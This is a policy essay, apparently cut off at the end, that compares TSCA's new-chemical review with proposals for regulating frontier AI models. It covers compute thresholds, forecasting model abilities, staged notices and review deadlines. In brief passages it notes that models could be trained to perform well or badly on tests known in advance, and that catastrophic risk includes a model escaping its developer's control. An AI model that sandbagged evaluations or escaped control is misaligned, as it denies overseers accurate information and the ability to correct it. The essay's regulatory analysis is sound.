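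Small models had already exposed this weakness by early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models crossed 10^26 operations. They also expected developers to rely more on post-training methods that improve a model's abilities with far less computing than the main training run. A law could count all of this computing and still underestimate the model's abilities.

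A model can also improve without further training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example of a model that does better on many tasks when given more time to reason before answering. This *inference-time computing* happens after training, so it doesn't add to the total counted under the law. Running hundreds of small models together on one problem doesn't add to that total either.

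Splitting a run is easier to deal with. A developer might stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, call the result a finished model, and later resume training under a new name. The U.S. House of Representatives text adds the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was weaker. Its final version had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, but it applied only if the starting model was already covered, which a model at 9 × 10^25 was not.

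A company's duty to notify under TSCA does not depend on a sale. If Pellworth used the hardener only in its own factory, that would still be a commercial use, and the company would have to file first. Most AI reporting rules focus on release, although a developer may have used the model for months between training and release. SB 53 and the FRONTIER text partly address this gap with regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

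Copying TSCA's research exemption would make the gap worse. The exemption covers small quantities of a chemical that a company uses for research on that chemical "or another substance". The AI equivalent would let a developer use an unreported model to design its successor, one of the internal uses that most worry safety researchers. The small-quantity condition wouldn't help either. EPA has a natural moment to step in when Pellworth moves from the grams its chemists work with to tons, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model the day after training ends.

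Some laws supplement the compute threshold with other criteria to catch efficient models. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later removed that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The minimum keeps the bill from covering more developers as computing gets cheaper, but it doesn't help catch small, capable models. The July FRONTIER text similarly lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

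### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the trigger should be a characteristic of the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator could then see all the company's risky activities, including how it protects its algorithms, screens employees and handles unreleased models.

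Some writers compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own controls fail. It makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. An AI model is closer to the bank's product because its safety depends on monitoring, safeguards and updates that the developer controls. An industrial chemical is closer to the drug, though significant new use rules exist because even a fixed molecule can become riskier when someone handles it differently.

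A company-based trigger would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly combine, adjust and extend existing models, and requiring a full report for every small change would be unreasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered developer should report at regular intervals on major new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests it ran to find them. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to raise capability substantially or create a substantial extra risk of severe harm.

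They raise two objections themselves. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay under the limit. They think this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier, and courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. The FRONTIER text adds affiliates' revenue and spending together. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small developers, which a $1 billion trigger would miss. They admit they have no very good answer to this.

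Spending on "AI research" is also much harder to define for a company that runs a search engine or sells phones than for one that does only AI research. The problem of defining a new model partly returns too, because someone still has to decide what counts as a "major decision", and initially that will be the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on what a developer should report than on which developers should report it. They accept that a compute trigger for company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER text both work roughly that way.

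### A new-use rule for models

The July FRONTIER text contains a provision similar to a significant new use rule. A developer would have to publish a new report when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a new feature. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for what qualifies.

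The AI version is still much weaker than the chemical version. The developer could publish its report on the day of the change, while Pellworth's competitor would have to file 90 days ahead and wait for EPA's finding. The criteria would also be general, so the developer would have to judge whether each change met them, whereas EPA makes that judgment in advance for each chemical.

A closer copy would have the regulator record, when a developer reported a model, the conditions under which its safety tests had been run. These might be that the weights stayed private, that the model could reason for no more than a certain time per question, and that it had no control over laboratory equipment. The developer would have to give notice before going beyond any of these conditions, training the model further above a set amount, or removing a safeguard that the tests had relied on. Nobody would have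 to decide whether the result was a "new model", and the list of conditions would cover inference-time computing, which a training threshold leaves out.

Writing such lists would require expert staff, and developers change their models far more often than Pellworth changes its hardener. If the regulator listed too much, it would be overwhelmed by notices about minor updates. Ninety days would also be a long time to delay a security fix, so urgent repairs would need a faster route.

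Notification rules are harder still to apply to models with published weights. A significant new use rule binds every company that makes or processes the chemical, and those companies need plants, suppliers and customers that an inspector can find. But anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and remove its safeguards in private. For these models, notice is useful only before the developer releases the weights.

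## Missing test data and how regulators fill the gap

A premanufacture notice can be complete even if nobody has tested the chemical, because the notice rules don't require Pellworth to start a new study. Pellworth must submit the test data it already holds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this includes data held by a parent company or subsidiary that worked on the hardener. If a study is still running when Pellworth files, the notice must include the laboratory's name, the expected completion date and any significant preliminary results.

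EPA can order tests on some chemicals after it has reviewed the notice, but TSCA did not let it require tests simply because a chemical was new. Congress let companies decide what to test, so EPA often has to judge a chemical's hazards without measurements of them.

### How much data companies send

The most detailed count is *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress. The agency checked 740 notices, from the program's first two years and from June 1982, for 45 items of information. About 96 percent gave physical or chemical data beyond what the law specified, but only 53 percent had any toxicity data. Only 17 percent included a test relevant to cancer, birth defects or mutations, the three effects that TSCA singles out for concern.

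Most of the tests that companies did submit were simple. About 43 percent of the notices included a test of a single oral dose in animals. Only 12 percent included a study of repeated doses, which are closer to what a worker experiences, and 9 percent included a test on fish.

Companies sent more data on the chemicals that were more likely to cause harm. They submitted toxicity data less often for polymers, whose large molecules are mostly inactive in the body, and more often for consumer products. But they submitted no toxicity data for about 30 percent of the non-polymers meant for consumer use and planned at more than 10,000 kilograms a year.

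Two decades later, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported EPA's estimate that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data, and that most had no test data at all. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 53 percent, because the Office of Technology Assessment examined the files and counted even a single skin-irritation result, whereas GAO repeated an EPA estimate that may have used a stricter definition.

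### Why a company may prefer not to know

Some toxicity tests take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to GAO. If Pellworth pays for one and finds liver damage in rats, it must send EPA the result and may face restrictions. If it skips the test, which is legal, it saves the money and has no result to report.

It is hard to show how often companies skip tests for this reason. The Office of Technology Assessment found that 59 percent of notices included single-dose oral data when planned first-year production was 1,000 kilograms or less, but only 37 percent did when it was more than 10,000 kilograms. The Office suggested that manufacturers might avoid testing a high-volume chemical because any hint of toxicity could lead EPA to ask for more tests. It also offered the more innocent explanation that the high-volume group contained many polymers.

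In the study's tables, the two rates for oral toxicity are almost the same once polymers are excluded, at 63 and 62 percent. A gap remains for mutation tests, at 34 percent for the smallest volumes and 23 percent for the largest. Polymers therefore explain most of the pattern, but not all. The rest could reflect manufacturers' fear of bad results or their long experience with similar chemicals.

Companies also have their own reasons to test. Of the notices for chemicals that would never leave the factory, 52 percent included oral toxicity data, compared with 42 percent of all other notices. Workers may be heavily exposed to such a chemical, and the company needs to know how to protect them.

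There is evidence that the cost of testing leads some companies to abandon new chemicals. By 2005 companies had withdrawn their notices for more than 1,600 of 32,000 new chemicals, sometimes after EPA had indicated that it would require tests or impose restrictions. An EPA official told GAO that companies often gave up when a chemical's market was uncertain, because they might never recover the cost of the tests. The Office of Technology Assessment had described companies making the same calculation in the program's early years. Without test results, nobody can tell which of the abandoned chemicals, if any, were dangerous.

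A regulator can weaken the incentive to leave data out by making assumptions wherever the company leaves a blank. EPA has warned companies since 2020 that it may use default values for missing information, and it published the main ones in November 2025, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's note *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA* (2025). A pessimistic default gives Pellworth a reason to measure the real value, but a generous one gives it a reason to leave the blank.

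### Predicting hazard from structure

When EPA has no test results for a chemical, it relies on structure-based prediction, which estimates the chemical's hazards from tested chemicals with similar molecules. For Pellworth's hardener, the prediction would work roughly as follows.

1. Reviewers start with the molecule's structure and estimate its basic properties, such as how easily it evaporates and how well it dissolves in water. An important one is log P, which measures how strongly a chemical prefers a fatty solvent to water. Chemists use it to predict whether a chemical will pass through skin or build up in fish.
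2. They search the scientific literature and EPA's own files, including confidential ones, for tested chemicals with a similar structure. These are called analogues.
3. They judge whether the likeness matters. Two molecules may look alike but differ in the one group of atoms that damages DNA. The body may also turn the hardener into something more toxic than the hardener itself.
4. They assign a level of concern to each effect, from low to high.
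5. They combine those levels with estimates of exposure to decide whether the hardener needs a closer look. About 20 percent of notices went on to a full review when GAO reported in 2005.

Some of this is done by equation. EPA has a program called ECOSAR that places a chemical in a class and then predicts its toxicity to fish, invertebrates and aquatic plants from tests on other members of that class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the equation for the hardener's class is

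log LC50 = 1.7 − 0.9 × log P,

where the LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish, in millimoles per liter. If the hardener's log P is 4, the LC50 is about 0.013 millimoles per liter. For a molecule that weighs 200 grams per mole, that is 2.5 milligrams per liter. EPA's scale in the early 1990s treated an LC50 between 1 and 100 as a moderate concern and anything below 1 as a high one, so the hardener would count as moderate.

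But the log P is usually an estimate too, and an error in it can carry through to the level of concern. If the true value is 5, the LC50 falls to about 0.3 milligrams per liter and the concern becomes high.

The method also depends on enough tested analogues, and many older chemicals lack basic data. Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found no basic toxicity results in the public record for nearly 75 percent of the top-volume chemicals in use. A year later, EPA found that only 7 percent of 2,863 high-volume chemicals had public data on all six basic measures, and 43 percent had data on none.

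### How well the predictions matched tests

In the early 1990s EPA and the European Commission compared predictions by EPA's experts with the Commission's test results for the same chemicals. The Commission had these results because European law already required a standard set of tests for new chemicals. The EPA (1993) *Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships* reports the comparison for 144 chemicals, though fewer for some effects. For most physical properties and for toxicity to fish, a prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the measured value.

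| Property or effect | Agreement with tests | What the predictions got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling point (within 50°C) | 50% | Solids especially |
| Log P | About 60% | Salts, metal compounds and chemicals that react with water |
| Vapor pressure | 63% | Errors in both directions |
| Solubility in water | 68% | Errors in both directions |
| Breakdown in the environment | 93% | Few errors, but the two sides measured different things |
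| Toxicity of a single oral dose | 85% | Rated 18 of 21 harmful chemicals as low concern |
| Skin irritation | 82% | Missed 8 of 22 irritants |
| Eye irritation | 78% | Missed 13 of 39 irritants |
| Skin allergy | 84% | Missed 19 of 28 allergens |
| Mutations | 85%, or 94% after adjustment | Rated 6 chemicals with positive tests as low concern |
| General toxicity over 28 days | 57% | Rated 30% of chemicals too low and 14% too high |
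| Acute toxicity to fish | 82% | Rated 7% too low and 11% too high |

Several of the high percentages are less impressive than they look, because most of the chemicals were harmless in the test concerned. Of the 142 chemicals tested for oral toxicity, 121 were of low concern, so marking every chemical "low" would have been right 85 percent of the time, as often as EPA's experts were. For skin allergy, the same rule would have been right 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the experts. A regulator mainly wants to find the few dangerous chemicals, and for these two effects the predictions missed most of them.

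The agreement rate for mutation reaches 94 percent only if 12 disputed chemicals count as correct predictions. Predictions and tests initially disagreed on 21 of 144 chemicals. For 12 of these, EPA argued that the test was probably wrong because the laboratory had used a method known to miss mutations caused by that class of chemical. The argument is plausible, and European officials accepted that the apparent false negatives in their own tests needed attention.

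The comparison was also somewhat unfair to EPA. Its reviewers concentrated on long-term harm and did not normally predict irritation, allergy or single-dose toxicity. The European sample contained more drugs and pesticides, and fewer polymers, than EPA usually saw. European laboratories tested each product as sold, impurities included, while EPA's reviewers assumed a pure substance. The study examined EPA's quick initial screening, not the detailed assessment that followed for the more worrying chemicals.

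The weak result on general toxicity is harder to excuse, because EPA routinely predicted this effect. Most of the errors were small, often a prediction of "low" where the test indicated "low-moderate", but they tended to underestimate toxicity. EPA concluded that it should consider requiring a repeated-dose study whenever it expected moderate or high exposure. Yet in 2005 EPA officials still told GAO that their models were more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a hazard. The 1993 results support that claim for fish but not for human health.

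One clear advantage of prediction was that it could raise concerns about effects the standard European tests didn't directly cover. EPA's experts flagged 66 of 143 chemicals for possible harms of this kind, such as cancer, birth defects or nerve damage. The European side called this "a considerable source of disquiet". But nobody could say how many of the 66 warnings were right, because there were no test results to compare them with.

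EPA judged its approach a useful screen that selective testing could improve, and noted that physical properties were the hardest to predict but among the cheapest to measure. The European Commission concluded that nearly all the required tests should be kept, although it was open to using predictions for environmental breakdown. Twelve national authorities ran the European system, and the Commission doubted that they could all reproduce the judgment of a small team that had worked together at one agency for years.

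Later checks were narrower. A 2001 study by the paint and coatings maker PPG found that the models predicted the toxicity of polymers to trout very well but were wrong about their toxicity to algae in about a quarter of cases. EPA told GAO that it had no specific program for validating its models. Environmental Defense Fund (2022) urged the agency to use its testing powers more, partly because new measurements would show how far it could trust the predictions.

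### Europe's required tests

The European scheme described in the 1993 study required a "base set" of tests for any new chemical sold at more than one metric ton a year. The company had to run more tests as sales grew. It could not save money by skipping required tests, because it could not sell the chemical without the results.

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took over this approach in 2007 and extended it to chemicals already in use. Its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one ton of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and the required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tons.

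Registration did not guarantee good data. In the early years, software checked incoming dossiers for completeness, but could confirm only that the company had put something in each required field. The agency added staff checks in 2016. When it examined dossiers in depth in 2018, it found important safety information missing from roughly three-quarters of them. It had picked many of those dossiers because it suspected a problem, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower.

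Many of the defects involved structure-based prediction. REACH lets a company submit results from a similar chemical instead of running a new test, which saves money and laboratory animals. The company has to show that the comparison is sound, and the agency repeatedly found that companies had not done so. The EU had thus moved the work of prediction from the regulator to companies with an interest in a favorable result.

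### The case against testing early

Chemical companies object that early tests would often be wasted. By 2005 EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 new-chemical submissions, but companies had manufactured only about 20,000 of the chemicals. If every company had paid for a full set of tests before filing, around half the money would have been spent on chemicals that never reached commercial production.

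Industry representatives also told GAO that some chemicals have short commercial lives and depend on quick decisions. A year-long study could outlast the market for a specialty chemical. The Office of Technology Assessment added that a fixed list of required tests would include some that reduced nobody's risk, but would also protect against both the company and EPA failing to realize that a missing result was important.

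These objections are strongest against requiring a large set of tests at filing, and weaker against requiring tests once production reaches a certain volume, as Europe did and as EPA has sometimes ordered for individual chemicals. By then the company knows that the product sells, and the cost of a study is small compared with the revenue from it. However, people are already using the chemical when the results arrive.

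### Forecasting a model that does not exist

A notice filed before an AI training run has an even larger gap in test data. Pellworth's chemists already have a few grams of the hardener that they could test, but an AI developer planning a training run has no model yet. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe an upcoming run's architecture, computing power, data, objectives and training methods. These are all plans, so a government would have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

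Developers do make such forecasts. They train a series of small models, measure how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

error = E + A × C^(−b).

C is the training compute, and E, A and b are numbers fitted to the small models. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. Extending the curve to a larger C gives the expected error of the big model.

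Using small models to predict how a larger one will behave resembles structure-based prediction, with the small models serving as analogues. The developer can build as many close analogues as it can afford, while EPA has to rely on someone having already tested one. But a government usually lacks access to the small models, so it would have to take the developer's word for how close they are.

The curve works well for text prediction. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted performance on a set of programming problems. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast. On one task, for example, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

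Forecasts of particular abilities are unreliable. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) predicted test scores for models trained with ten times more compute than the models used to make the forecasts. Forecasts of the average score across a large group of difficult tasks missed by about 6 percentage points, while forecasts for individual tasks missed by about 18. Danger usually comes from an individual ability, such as finding a flaw in a power company's software. If a developer forecasts a score of 40 percent on a hacking test and the regulator's limit is 50 percent, an error of 18 points makes the forecast nearly useless for deciding whether the model will exceed the limit.

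Forecasts by outsiders have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records, and experts in relevant fields, about future AI progress. The first group gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Predicting the progress of a whole field is harder than predicting one planned model, but a regulator reading a notice would be closer to these outsiders' position than to the developer's.

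Less public evidence is available on the newest models. A curve fitted to the main training run leaves out gains from post-training and longer reasoning. EPA's methods did worst on chemicals unlike those used to develop them, and a model trained in a new way presents the same problem.

### What tests of a finished model can establish

Testing a finished model replaces the forecast with a measurement, but the measurement may be narrow. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one of the most realistic tests so far. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus.

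Access to AI did not significantly change how many people completed the core tasks. About 5 percent of the AI group completed them, compared with about 7 percent of the other group. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to reveal a modest effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial also can't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, or how much a later model would help anyone. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released newer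 models.

Developers have to turn test results into a decision about risk. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for non-novel weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

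A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. A model that designs a working weapon component in a test has the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers used poor prompts, gave it too little time or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have. Toxicologists face the same difficulty, as the 12 doubtful mutation tests in the 1993 study showed. A "not crossed" entry in a government file would therefore mean little without the list of tests, the effort put into each one and the result that would have counted as crossing.

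### A staged notice for AI

A single notice would come either too early to contain test results or too late for the government to influence the training run. With a staged notice, the developer would submit each kind of information as soon as it is available. The table shows one possible version.

| Stage | Minimum contents | Tests not run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, data and methods; results from smaller models; a forecast, with a range, for each listed dangerous ability | Tests the developer does not plan to run, with reasons |
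| During training | Results of a short automated test set at a fixed point; any change to the plan; a comparison with the forecast | Planned tests that the developer delayed or dropped |
| Before release, or before substantial internal use if that comes first | Full test set on the model after post-training, with and without safeguards; the time and tools the testers had | Every listed test without a result, with reasons |

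In the 90-day run described earlier, which uses 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer would file its plan and forecasts before day 1. On day 45, it would pause training to save a copy of the half-trained model and run the short test set on it. If the model could already solve hacking problems that the developer had forecast even the finished version couldn't solve, the government would have about six weeks' warning before the run ended, and more before release.

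The mid-training update is the least certain part of the scheme. A half-trained model has not had its post-training, so it may perform badly on tests that the finished model will pass easily. The developer could first give a copy of the model a brief round of post-training, at extra cost. Even then, a low score would be weak evidence of safety, so the government should treat the update mainly as a chance to catch an unexpectedly high score.

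Like the base set for European chemicals, the minimum test set would prevent a developer from avoiding a bad result on a listed ability by not testing for it. The industry's argument about waste would be weaker for AI than for chemicals, because few companies train models at this scale and a large training run costs far more than a set of automated tests. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, however, takes months and would delay a release. A sensible rule might require one only when cheaper tests had raised concern, much as EPA recommended targeted studies in 1993.

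Any fixed list of required tests will miss some hazards. Europe's base set left out tests for cancer and birth defects, and AI models gain new abilities much faster than chemists discover new kinds of toxicity. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on tests they know in advance. The regulator would need the power to revise the list quickly and keep some tests secret. It should also keep TSCA's rule that a company hands over every relevant result it has, so that a developer that discovers an unlisted danger must report it.

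The record of tests not run would take little effort to produce, and it would remove an ambiguity that has troubled EPA since 1979. When Pellworth's notice contains no cancer study, EPA can't tell whether the company thought the study unnecessary, couldn't afford it or preferred not to know the result. TSCA already requires companies to describe unfinished studies. The AI version would also cover studies that never began, and the developer would have to choose among a few stated reasons, such as "not technically possible", "not relevant to this model" or "no time before release". Experience with REACH suggests that some developers would give meaningless answers, so the regulator's staff would have to read the answers and be able to reject them.

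Staged notices would also provide a regular check on predictions, which EPA has mostly lacked. Each run would yield a forecast and, some months later, a test result for the same ability. The 1993 project had to assemble such pairs specially, and EPA had no routine program to continue the work. The AI record would grow slowly, with only a few frontier runs a year. Developers might also inflate their forecasts so that no result looked surprising. A regulator could discourage that by publishing how far each company's forecasts had been too high or too low.

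## What happens when the review period ends

Until 2016, new chemicals had *default clearance*, meaning a company could start making one when the review period ended unless EPA had acted to stop it. The 2016 amendments to TSCA replaced this with an *affirmative determination*, under which the company must wait until EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risk.

Suppose that on day 80 EPA's toxicologists suspect that Pellworth's hardener damages the liver, but they have not finished their assessment. Under the old rule, Pellworth could start production after day 90 unless EPA extended the review or moved to restrict the chemical. Under the current rule, Pellworth has to wait for EPA to finish, however late it is. If EPA misses the deadline, the amended Act generally requires it to refund Pellworth's fee, but the refund is small compared with the losses from an idle factory. A slow review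 used to expose workers and customers to a chemical that nobody had finished assessing, whereas now the company loses sales and its customers go without the product.

### Five possible findings

Section 5(a)(3) of the amended Act requires EPA to end each review with one of five findings.

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | EPA must restrict or ban it |
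| EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | EPA must issue an order limiting or prohibiting it |
| EPA has too little information, and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | EPA must issue an order limiting or prohibiting it |
| The company will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and a lot of it may reach people or the environment | EPA must issue an order limiting or prohibiting it |
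| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start at once |

EPA is not allowed to consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. It also has to account for people who are more exposed or more vulnerable than average, such as workers and pregnant women.

Under the old law, EPA did not have to publish a safety finding on the chemicals it let through. According to Wiley Rein, this left the outcomes "a veritable mystery to outsiders".

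### Orders when information is missing

An order can prohibit production or let it begin under conditions. EPA usually negotiates the conditions with the company, which then signs a consent order. The conditions may include protective equipment, limits on volume or releases to water, and tests that the company must finish by a certain point. Pellworth's order might allow two years of production if workers wear gloves, and forbid any more until the company sends EPA a repeated-dose study in rats.

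Before 2016, EPA often needed some evidence of risk before it could demand more. The problem was worst for chemicals already on the Inventory. To require tests on one, EPA had to write a rule, which often took years, and justify the rule by finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. Wiley Rein points out that this finding frequently depended on the information EPA was trying to get. The agency turned to negotiated testing agreements and, increasingly, to worst-case modeling.

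EPA had more power to restrict new chemicals. Before 2016, it could restrict one for lack of information if it also showed either a possible risk or substantial expected exposure, and it could show a possible risk by predicting from similar molecules. But a chemical with modest planned production and no close analogues might have met neither condition, even though EPA knew least about chemicals of this kind. Since 2016, lack of information alone has been a sufficient reason to regulate.

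EPA can conclude that it doesn't know enough about a chemical and still let the company start making it, so an affirmative determination is not always a finding of safety.

In August 2026 CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to review consent orders of this kind for two new chemicals used in making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). According to Earthjustice, the environmental law group that announced the suit, EPA identified possible harms including cancer, neurological damage and sudden death, but said it lacked the information to calculate the risks. The orders require the companies to stop manufacturing after certain time limits unless they or an industry consortium have submitted the results of specified tests.

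The statute requires EPA to limit a chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. It is hard for EPA to show that its limits are strict enough when it can't say how large the risk is. EPA would probably answer that controls on exposure can protect workers even from a hazard of unknown size. That is plausible for a sealed process in a chip factory but less so for a paint. If courts required test results before production, a finding of insufficient information would work much like Europe's rule of "no data, no market".

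### Outcomes before and after 2016

Under the old rule, nearly nine in ten new chemicals went ahead without restriction. GAO reported in 2005 that EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11 percent. In almost half of those cases, about 5 percent of the total, the company withdrew its notice. EPA restricted or took some other action on the remaining chemicals, roughly 6 percent of the total.

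Since 2016, EPA has regulated the majority of new chemicals, according to Wiley Rein. Even without an exact percentage, this is a large change.

Part of the increase in restrictions may come from a change in what companies file. Low-volume exemption requests now outnumber full notices, and EPA grants most of them. If companies send their less worrying chemicals through the exemption, the remaining full notices will be riskier on average, and EPA would restrict more of them under any rule. The restrictions also range from a requirement to wear gloves to a near ban. Neither figure shows how many chemicals companies have abandoned since 2016.

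### Did the change make people safer?

The case for the change rests largely on how little EPA could do after the review period. Over TSCA's first 40 years, the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule restricting an existing chemical under its main power to do so, for the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. It also tried to ban asbestos, whose dangers were well known, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the ban because EPA had not adequately considered milder measures. So if EPA missed the 90-day deadline and the hardener was cleared by default, the agency had little prospect of restricting it afterwards.

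The same argument is somewhat weaker today. Congress also strengthened EPA's power over existing chemicals in 2016, removing the requirement to choose the "least burdensome" restriction. EPA has since banned many uses of several chemicals, including asbestos. It can now correct a mistake in the first review more easily, although doing so can take years.

Critics of the change say that it keeps older, more dangerous chemicals in use, because factories keep using an old solvent while EPA reviews a safer one. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee made a broader version of this complaint in 2026. In its summary of a draft bill, quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, the committee called the process "both uncertain and costly" and said that it discourages companies from developing new chemicals.

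The fall in full notices since 2015 fits this complaint but doesn't prove it. Some companies may have turned to exemptions instead. More importantly, nobody can tell whether the missing chemicals would have been safer than the ones they might have replaced, since most notices arrive without the test data needed to compare them. A company that calls its new solvent an improvement has a strong case for a quick decision if it has tested both that solvent and the old one, but not if the new one is untested.

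Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026) describes a proposal that partly follows this distinction. It would give priority to new chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits, which rewards companies for testing. It would also give priority to chemicals needed for national security or important domestic supply chains, whether or not they are safer.

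### Proposals to change the law again

House Republicans released that proposal as a discussion draft on January 15, 2026. It would change several parts of TSCA, speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns that EPA could raise about a new chemical. The Senate committee released its own draft on February 26. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison from Wiley Rein, explains that the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals. Both drafts would renew EPA's authority to charge companies fees for its reviews.

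At a Senate hearing on March 4, Republicans and industry representatives called the current restrictions burdensome. Democrats replied that EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026). In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, warning of harm to children, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

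Congress then postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended EPA's fee authority only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). In November, Aidala thought Congress might still renew the fees before the session ends but was unlikely to make larger changes to TSCA (Aidala, 2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the requirement for an affirmative determination looks safe for now.

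### The same choice for AI

American proposals for AI differ on what should happen if the government has not finished reviewing a model when the review period ends. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, is closest to the current chemical rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, is closer to the old chemical rule.

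Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to do it. The evaluation would cover the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

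Even if CAISI finished its review on time, it could not block a release. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide what to do, publish the findings and explain its response. CAISI would have less power than EPA had even in 1976, when EPA could propose an order and ask a court to enforce it. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would therefore lose only a warning.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that can't delay its products, but there are other reasons for such rules. An evaluation of a new kind of ability may be wrong, and a single agency with a veto could delay useful models for political reasons or because it was short of staff. A newer model may also resist misuse better than the one it replaces, just as a new solvent may be safer than an older one.

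*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a section-by-section critique for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, argues that the deadline would weaken the rule most when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a time-limited extension when it runs late. An extension would make the evaluation more likely to happen, although a developer could still ignore the result. Khan adds that, for the worst risks, publishing a warning does not prevent the release, and suing the company afterwards does not undo the harm. About a week after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a much stricter system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests.

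Executive Order 14409 is less demanding of developers than either company's proposal. Its voluntary window of government access lasts at most 30 days, and the text in the Federal Register gives officials no way to extend it. The window closes when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the public release may come later.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would not have to wait for the government before releasing a model, but the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping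 to make a weapon or escaping the developer's control. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

The secretary would act in two steps. The secretary can issue a *provisional order* on only a preliminary determination, before anyone has completed a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A *final order* requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons.

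Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on day 0.

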